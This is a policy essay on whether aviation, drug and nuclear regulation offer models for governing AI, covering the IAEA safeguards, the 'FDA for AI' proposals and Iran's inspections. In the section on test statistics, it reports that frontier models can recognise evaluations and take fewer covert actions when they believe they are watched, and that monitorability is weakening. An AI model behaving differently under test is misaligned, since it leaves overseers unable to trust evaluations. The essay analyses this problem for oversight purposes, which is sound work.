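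The Assembly has used the opt-out procedure for infectious disease. The International Health Regulations, which it last rewrote in 2005, bind 196 states. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO's Director-General can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but cannot order them, and governments face no penalty for reporting late. The Assembly adopted the latest amendments in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025, much faster than most treaties do. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

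The 24-hour duty is a promising precedent for reporting AI incidents because it requires a government to share information without handing over a decision. But a government can only report what it knows, and companies would be the first to discover many AI incidents.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO took the slower route of a treaty for its newest rules on pandemics. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding, on 20 May 2025, about three and a half years after governments agreed to negotiate it. The agreement does not yet bind any country. WHO (2026) explained in May that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Sixty states must then ratify it before it enters into force.

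The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange in which countries where a dangerous pathogen appears quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that use them share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators disagree about how closely to tie the two. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), African governments and several allies want neither kind of sharing to go ahead without the other. The African group proposed that countries or regions keep the samples and data, and that a manufacturer sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that companies may obtain the genetic sequences anyway.

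Some disagreements are more basic. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators were still discussing in September 2026 what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and whether to draw up a list. They had already missed their deadline of the May 2026 Assembly. After another round of talks in November, governments recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the text will be ready for signature more than seven years after COVID-19 began to spread.

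That precedent is discouraging because few subjects could have had more political attention. A general AI treaty could easily stall over a similar exchange. Countries without frontier developers may ask for computing power and access to models in return for accepting common rules, and countries that have both may refuse to promise them.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

National agencies, not the UN, decide which drugs reach patients, which suggests that a national agency is also the natural place to start with AI. Two reports develop this idea in some detail. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked mainly at how the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. It recommended that developers prove safety at several checkpoints during a model's development and use, and that regulators be able to examine the evidence directly. In *Lessons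 from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, based in New York, stressed that the FDA's leverage comes from its control over market entry, since companies produce costly evidence because they cannot sell without it.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it. Regulators would struggle to define the product and could not put probabilities on some of the harms, which might spread well beyond the model's users. Several companies may also share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule approval out, but thought regulators should first develop better tests and learn from narrower rules. Developers have since released far more capable models, many of which carry out long tasks on their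 own, making the practical problems more pressing.

A drug has an intended use, so the regulator knows what outcome to measure, such as whether a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure. People use the same general-purpose model to write software, study for exams and talk about their marriages, so there is no single outcome to measure. A regulator could instead test for particular dangers, such as how much a model helps a novice to make a biological weapon. That would be closer to the 1938 Act, which required tests of safety alone, than to the 1962 amendments. The regulator would also not be weighing benefits against risks, as the FDA does when it approves a highly toxic cancer drug. The cancer patient gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, whereas a model that helps one user write code could help another attack a hospital.

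The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, nearly all for narrow tasks such as spotting signs of a stroke on a scan. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss chatbots for mental health, the agency had not authorised any that used generative AI. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company can therefore avoid FDA regulation by selling a chatbot as a companion rather than a therapist, even if lonely or suicidal people use it in much the same way.

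Drug companies pay for most of their own trials, so AI tests should not be disqualified just because developers pay for them. The public is protected because the drug company commits to a method beforehand, gives the reviewers its data and needs their permission to sell the drug. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, already tests some frontier models before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents, much as regulators follow a drug. But AISI issues no licences, so it cannot withhold approval if a developer dislikes its findings.

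Deciding when a changed model becomes a new product is harder still. A pill's active ingredient stays the same for years, but a developer may retrain a model, connect it to the internet or alter its standing instructions several times in a month, and any of these can change what it can do. A full review each time would be unworkable, and a single review at launch would soon be out of date. Guidance the FDA completed in December 2024 offers a partial answer for medical software. A manufacturer may describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and once the agency approves that plan, changes within it need no new application. This suits updates whose effects the manufacturer can foresee, but developers often discover a frontier model's abilities only after training it.

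At least one bill before the US Congress would require approval before an AI model's release, but a powerful model could cause harm earlier, while its developer is still using it internally. Under the FDA's system, a company needs permission before it gives a new drug to humans for the first time. AI rules that closely followed this system would involve a regulator before the first risky use of a model, as well as before its sale.

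### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose an agency settles all this and runs *n* independent tests of a model without seeing any harm. As with failure-free flying hours, the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate per test is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tests, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If users sent the model ten million similar requests each day, up to 10,000 of them could cause harm.

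Drug regulators know that trials can miss serious side effects. Under a 1994 ICH guideline, companies should follow at least 100 patients for a year when a drug is meant for long-term use. The guideline notes that even if no serious side effect appears, one could still occur in up to 3 per cent of patients. Regulators accept this partly because they can keep monitoring the drug after approval. An AI regulator would have an advantage, because it could run far more tests than a drug company can recruit patients. But the tests would have to be independent of one another, since the agency would learn little more from three thousand rewordings of ten questions than from the ten questions themselves.

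The tests also have to resemble ordinary use, and they may not if the model can recognise a test, as Bengio warned the Dialogue that frontier models can. Suppose the model in the example recognises nine out of ten tests. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests would then go unrecognised. In the worst case, the model's behaviour in the tests it recognises reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise, and the agency could rely only on those 300. The upper bound would then be 3/300, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the bound calculated from all 3,000 tests.

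That worst case may be too pessimistic, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. But there is some evidence that behaviour does change. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI varied how strongly models believed they were being evaluated. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were.

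Drug trials hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, so that their expectations do not affect the result. AI testers face a related problem, because they would have to keep the product itself from detecting that it is being tested. They can make tests more realistic, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test, but that reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report AISI published in December, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

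### The AI Child Safety Pledge

Guterres applied the comparison with medicine most directly to children. Opening the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach (Guterres, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). First, no company should deploy such a system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. Second, companies must keep their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must find, report and take down any that appear. Third, if a child seems to be in distress, the system must stop and connect the child with a person who can help.

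In the same July speech, he used the sentence about holding the makers of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy to account, which he repeated to the Security Council in November. He was asking for both proof before sale and responsibility afterwards, and his demand for proof came with a proposal.

But his claim that medicines reach children only after proof of safety was too generous. Doctors may lawfully give children a drug that companies have tested only on adults, and for decades they routinely did. The US Congress did not make paediatric studies compulsory for many new drugs until 2003. In that respect, the rule on testing would require more of AI companies than regulators long required of drug companies. It would also be much easier to evade, because no agency would judge the tests or stop a launch.

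Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the Panel, gave the meeting an example of what the rule on distress is meant to prevent. UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records her account of a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he call for help. The resulting court case was settled in 2026, so accountability came through a lawsuit after the harm, as it did with Vioxx.

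The pledge is voluntary. Guterres named no signatories or means of enforcement when he announced it, and there appears to be no public list of companies that have signed since. Governments and companies have joined two separate but related efforts. Seventeen countries, including Brazil, France, Japan and Kenya, had joined a Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI by its launch the next day, according to UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). The United States and China were not among them.

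The other is a French-led charter on safer AI for children, presented at the Paris Peace Forum in November. OpenAI signed it and promised $2 million for research, according to the company's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The charter contains shared principles and a research programme whose scientists keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results. The research could supply some of the measurements a regulator would need. The charter falls well short of the request described in 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Before the Geneva meeting, more than 120 organisations and experts asked governments to require proof that an AI system likely to affect children is safe before it goes on sale. Any of the seventeen governments could pass such a law for its own market without waiting for the UN, as the United States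 did for drugs in 1938.

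## Nuclear energy, with binding inspections but voluntary safety standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent organisation in Vienna that reports to the UN, works to catch governments that secretly break their promises on nuclear weapons. It does this through safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Neither ICAO, which audits aviation regulators, nor WHO, which assesses medicines, exists to detect secret violations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes IAEA safeguards as the model that writers on international AI governance cite most often.

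However, safeguards do not make power stations safe. An inspector could account for all the uranium at a plant whose reactor is about to melt down. Separate treaties cover safety, and they give the IAEA much less power over governments. Guterres spoke of nuclear energy and of holding its makers to account, which is mainly a claim about safety. Most proposals for an AI agency, though, copy the safeguards.

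### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first proposal for international control of nuclear energy was also the most ambitious. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, asked the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission to support an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

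The Soviet Union replied five days later that states should ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch expected his terms to be accepted.

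Governments then settled for less. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in December 1953, and the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in July 1957. At first the agency could inspect only the projects it assisted and whatever else a state chose to put under safeguards, so a government could accept inspectors at one reactor and refuse them at another.

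The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed most of that gap. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Each non-nuclear state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It cannot opt out of inspections by filing a difference, as it could with an aviation standard, though it can leave the NPT on three months' notice.

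### How inspectors account for plutonium

The operator of a plant keeps a ledger of its nuclear material and regularly measures what is there. IAEA inspectors check the ledger and repeat some of the measurements. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. Its books show that 105 kg should remain, but the staff measure 104 kg, leaving 1 kg of "material unaccounted for". That is an eighth of the 8 kg that the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets as the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture.

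A gap in the plutonium balance can arise without theft, because plutonium often takes the form of powders and solutions, which stick to pipes, and every measurement has some error. At plants that reprocess plutonium, the IAEA expects the error in a balance to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. For the 120 kg this plant had to account for, that is 1.2 kg, so a gap of 1 kg is unremarkable. A gap of 8 kg would be more than six standard deviations and would need explaining.

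The same percentage is a serious problem at a large plant. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured its stock once, 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Somebody could remove enough for several bombs, and the gap would be no larger than ordinary measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Inspection is easier at most power reactors, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies and the material unaccounted for should be zero.

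How often IAEA inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used fuel, and three to twelve months for the low-enriched uranium that most power stations use.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

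Inspectors cannot find undeclared material by checking a country's nuclear accounts. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and that this failure drove governments to strengthen the inspections.

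The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. Inspectors also use tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the satellites and spies that the IAEA lacks.

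Baker found no known major failures where the Protocol applied, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed secret facilities. But states choose whether to accept the Protocol, and those with something to hide are less likely to do so. In the early 2020s, Hiroshima for Peace counted 45 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no Protocol in force. The IAEA could vouch only for the material those countries had declared.

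### Safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The IAEA also publishes safety standards on matters from reactor design to emergency planning. They bind the agency's own operations and projects it assists, but are voluntary for most states. National regulators license and inspect nuclear plants and can order them to close.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force a month later, because it needed only three states to consent. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, a party must promptly tell the IAEA and the countries at risk when and where it happened and what is known about it.

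Chernobyl had made secrecy very hard to defend, and negotiators could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published the year before. The new duty was also easier for governments to accept because it did not require them to rebuild a reactor or admit an inspector.

Rules on how to run a plant took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. The treaty is binding, but most of its duties are general. For instance, each party must have a licensing system and a regulator, and must separate that regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power. About every three years, each government writes a report on its own compliance. The other parties read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting largely closed to the public. They can criticise a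 government that falls short, but the treaty provides no penalty for non-compliance.

Japan's experience shows how limited the effect of peer review can be. Japan had belonged to the Convention from the start, but its safety regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan created an independent regulator in 2012. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention to require safety upgrades at existing plants where reasonably achievable, but the United States and others objected. In 2015 the parties instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

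The case for peer review is that governments might not have joined a stricter treaty, and that engineers speak more openly when their country doesn't face a penalty. Aviation investigators avoid assigning blame for a similar reason. But governments will also close their airspace to an unsafe airline, while a country that distrusts its neighbour's reactor has no equivalent way to keep out the fallout.

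### Why the reactor's maker rarely pays

Liability is where Guterres's claim that makers had to answer for the technology fits nuclear energy least well. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the company that operates a plant is liable for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. It is also the only company that victims can sue, a rule lawyers call channelling. Even if a faulty design causes the accident, the reactor's designer owes the victims nothing, and the operator can recover its costs from the designer only if their contract says so. The treaties require the operator to carry insurance and usually allow governments to cap what it owes.

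This helps victims, who do not have to prove negligence or identify which of several hundred suppliers made the failed part, and who know that the defendant has insurance. But governments also wanted to protect a new industry. American manufacturers in the 1950s were unwilling to sell reactors, at home or abroad, if one accident could bankrupt them.

Japanese law channels liability in the same way, so TEPCO owed the compensation for Fukushima, which has exceeded ten trillion yen. The Japanese state advanced most of the money. General Electric designed the reactors and supplied some of them. Nearly 4,000 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016. People outside the Soviet Union who lost crops or livestock after Chernobyl had even less recourse, because the Soviet Union had joined neither convention.

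Influenced by the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, India's parliament tried a different rule in 2010, giving nuclear operators a right to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American reactor makers then stayed out of the Indian market, and India removed the right in December 2025. The episode suggests that makers can often refuse accountability when a country wants their product badly enough.

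Lawmakers would face a similar choice with AI. Suppose a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers and the model harms a patient. Channelling would make the hospital liable and shield the developer, although the developer was probably better placed to prevent the fault. But many frontier developers offer their models mainly as an online service, which brings them much closer to being both maker and operator. For them, the nuclear rule would concentrate liability on the right company.

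### Who escapes inspection, and who acts on a violation

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA inspects only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty offer a list of civilian facilities, and the agency selects some of them to inspect. Countries without nuclear weapons therefore face the heaviest inspections.

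When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can withdraw technical help. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference of all members. The Statute requires the board to report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the country's nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

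The board reported Iran to the Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions in exchange for strict limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under an unusual provision, if a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this provision, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force, so enforcement depends on the governments that are willing to apply them.

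### Inspections in Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, largely because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since.

Inspectors have also not verified Iran's most dangerous material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the stock as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA would normally check every month. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, which is more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency also does not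 know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see on the day the bombing began.

Grossi told the IAEA's board in November 2025 that his staff had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In June, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported that visits would go ahead after the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, but the fighting restarted within weeks. In November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had reached only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

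Iran says it has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them. Its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He relied on two rules of treaty law, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and the other on fundamental changes in circumstances.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States answered in a joint statement that no safety reason now prevents a visit and that a state can never suspend safeguards (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

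Iran's argument is strongest for ruined buildings that may be bombed again and much weaker for paperwork, because Iran could tell the IAEA in writing where the uranium is. The four governments say it has sent no information about its declared facilities and material. But Iran also fears what an enemy might do with that information. It complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for guarantees of confidentiality.

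The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. The Council met on 27 October, but new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. By the end of November Iran had added a condition for inspections. *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that the head of the country's nuclear organisation ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes.

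The safeguards partly worked in Iran. Other governments know how much uranium Iran had in June 2025 because inspectors had measured it, and they know that nobody has checked it since. But inspectors could not force their way in or protect the sites from attack.

The dispute also damaged the NPT, the treaty behind the inspections. Its parties review it every five years, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed document. The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews. The NPT remains in force, and its parties' duties do not depend on these documents. But non-nuclear states accepted inspections partly in return for progress on disarmament,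 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

### Inspecting something that people can copy

Uranium is hard to make into a weapon without large plants, and it leaves traces that a swab can pick up. An inventory check can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the plant then has 8 kg less, but it would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

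Capabilities are even harder to inspect. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no equivalent way to measure what a model can do. It warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. Many proposals would therefore track advanced chips as the nearest counterpart to nuclear material.

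A limit on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, would also be less stable than the 8 kg figure, which rests on physics that does not change. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so the limit would have to be lowered regularly to keep covering equally dangerous models.

Baker is more optimistic, at least about training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. For example, states worry that inspections will expose their data centres, but nearly all of them agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker wrote this in 2023, before anyone bombed Iran's declared facilities. The bombing gives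 governments a new reason to hesitate before listing their data centres, although foreign intelligence agencies probably already knew where most of the Iranian facilities were.

### What states would get for accepting inspectors

The NPT offers non-nuclear states peaceful technology in exchange for inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses this bargain as a model for AI, drawing on earlier work by Klein and Patrick. In an AI version, computing power and access to models would take the place of reactors.

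Offering nuclear technology in return for inspections has a mixed history. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports, including safeguards. The bargain worked better once suppliers coordinated, because a buyer who refused inspectors had fewer other suppliers to turn to. AI suppliers would find it harder to secure such a bargain, because a government that can download a capable model for free has less reason to admit inspectors in return for one.

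Applied to AI, the bargain would also focus inspections on the wrong countries. The NPT was meant to stop more states from getting the bomb, so it put most of the burden on states without one. The most urgent risks from frontier AI come from the few leading companies, most of them American or Chinese. Under an agreement that copied the NPT closely, inspectors would check Brazil and Kenya thoroughly, while the United States and China could choose which data centres to show them.

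*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests giving the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra voting power in a new body, as the IAEA does for countries advanced in nuclear technology. That might persuade them to join, but it would be a poor deal for other countries unless the leading countries also accepted full inspections.

### Whether rivals want the same thing

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they submitted identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967. They could cooperate because neither wanted West Germany, or a dozen other countries, to have the bomb, and because the treaty let both keep their own weapons while placing the main duties on other countries.

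Washington and Beijing may share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers critics who doubt that governments agree enough on the danger by pointing to remarkable agreement among the key states that frontier AI could threaten national security. But agreeing that a technology is dangerous can just as easily make rivals race for it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed about the power of the atomic bomb in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. A treaty against spreading AI to third parties looks more achievable than one that slows the two leading countries, but it would not address most of Guterres's concern about frontier developers.

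Baker draws a more practical lesson, that governments could begin AI inspections on a small scale and widen the inspectors' powers later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA had been visiting a few reactors for years before the NPT gave it access to whole countries. The drawback is that this takes a long time, since forty years passed between the IAEA's Statute and the Additional Protocol.

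A duty to report accidents could come much sooner. Governments could draft guidelines now on what an AI developer must tell its own government, and what that government must tell others, about a serious incident that may cross borders. If a disaster then made secrecy indefensible, as Chernobyl did, negotiators could work from those guidelines.

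## What the three regimes share, and whether accountability produced trust

National authorities do most of the licensing and punishing in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. International bodies mostly set minimum standards, check on governments or track nuclear material. The table uses the United States as its national example because American regulators influenced practice in all three fields, though they were not always the first.

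| | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering disasters | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Contaminated antitoxin, 1901; sulfanilamide, 1937; thalidomide, 1957–61 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945; Chernobyl, 1986 |
| First US regulator | Department of Commerce, 1926 | Public Health and Marine-Hospital Service, 1902 (vaccines and serums only) | Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 |
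| First international rule | Paris Convention, signed 1919 | Brussels agreement on potent drugs, 1906; still no treaty on approval | IAEA Statute, in force 1957 |
| Whom international rules bind now | ICAO members, unless they notify a difference | No state, as far as drug approval is concerned | States that ratify each treaty |
| Who checks | National authorities; ICAO audits them | National regulators; WHO for some large buyers | National regulators for safety; IAEA for nuclear material |
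| What happens on breach | Grounding, fines, loss of access to foreign airspace | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, fines, lawsuits | For safety, a national closure order; for safeguards, a report to the Security Council |

### Whether disasters came first

Medicine fits the expected order best. In 1901 a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus killed thirteen children in St. Louis, and the next year Congress required makers of vaccines and serums to be licensed. Sulfanilamide and thalidomide led to stricter laws in 1938 and 1962. The 1906 Brussels agreement only standardised the strength of certain potent drugs, and serious international work on drug approval came decades later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, describes the same sequence in many industries, where governments required rigorous outside checks only after serious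 incidents.

Aviation fits the pattern less well. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created the FAA two years later. But the federal government had been certifying aircraft and pilots since the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The industry had wanted that law because its leaders believed that the aeroplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action", according to a passage quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

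The first international rules came earlier still, in the Paris Convention, signed in October 1919. Regular passenger flights between London and Paris were then less than two months old. The convention required an aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness and its pilot to have a licence. A commission could change most of the technical rules by a three-quarters vote, and its changes bound every member, without the opt-out that ICAO later allowed. Governments were responding to the First World War rather than to an air disaster. The war had shown that aircraft could cross any border, and governments wanted to settle who controlled the air above a country. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

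The Paris Convention is the most hopeful exception for the UN, because it shows that states can agree on binding technical rules for a very young industry. But it left national authorities to issue the certificates and licences.

In nuclear energy, the disaster was the deliberate use of the atomic bomb. Congress responded in 1946 by giving the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material. Baruch presented his plan, the first international proposal, to the UN that same year. The commission gained the power to license private power stations in 1954, twenty-five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It also promoted nuclear power, and Congress did not move safety regulation to a separate agency until the 1970s.

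*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how geneticists in the 1970s voluntarily stopped certain experiments before any disaster had occurred, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In 1975, about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments, which the US government soon turned into guidelines. The research community was small and mostly agreed about the risk. Gene editing later became much easier, and in 2018 a scientist in China announced the first babies with edited genomes. The work broke national rules, and other researchers who knew of it had not stopped it.

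In aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, strict rules have usually, but not always, come after a disaster. National regulators were sometimes set up after an international agreement, but no international body in these fields has managed for long without national regulators.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

Guterres said that the three technologies "earned" trust, which implies both that people trust them and that they deserve it. People sometimes trust things that don't deserve it, as parents did in 1937 when they gave their children Massengill's elixir, which killed some of the children. The evidence for the two claims is also quite different, because the first is about people's attitudes and the second depends on how often the technologies fail and whether anyone competent is watching.

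Flying rates well for safety in most polls. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) reports a survey of 1,112 US adults in February 2025, shortly after a collision near Washington. In it, 64 per cent called plane travel very or somewhat safe, down from 71 per cent a year earlier, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Americans’ confidence in air travel safety dips slightly after Washington plane crash*. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(4.0² + 4.1²), or 5.7 points. The seven-point fall was probably real, but small.

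Americans had much more confidence in pilots than in the organisations that Guterres's argument credits. AP-NORC's *Despite recent safety incidents, most adults think air travel is generally safe* (2024) reported that 45 per cent of the 1,152 adults polled in January 2024 had a great deal of confidence in pilots to keep flying safe, while only about 20 per cent had that much confidence in federal agencies, airlines or aircraft manufacturers. A "great deal" is a demanding standard. When AP-NORC also counted people with "a moderate amount" of confidence in 2025, the figure for federal agencies was 55 per cent, down from 62 per cent. The fall came from Democrats, after a Republican administration took over, so some of the trust in regulators that polls measure is evidently an opinion of the government of the day.

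Poll results also depend on the wording of the question. In March 2026, 77 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that the overall safety record of US airline travel was good or excellent, despite a recent crash at LaGuardia Airport. A month earlier, YouGov had surveyed 2,210 adults for a travel website, The Points Guy (2026), and 45 per cent of those who fly said recent safety incidents had made them more nervous. Both can be true, since people can respect the safety record and still be nervous about flying.

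Medicine shows a wider gap between trust in the product and trust in its maker. In an August 2019 Gallup poll of Americans' views of 25 industries, the pharmaceutical industry came last, with 58 per cent negative and 27 per cent positive. Price was probably a large part of the reason. Yet most American adults take prescription drugs, so many trust the drugs enough to take them despite disliking the companies that sell them. Accountability may explain this, because patients who know that a regulator has checked a drug have less need to trust its manufacturer.

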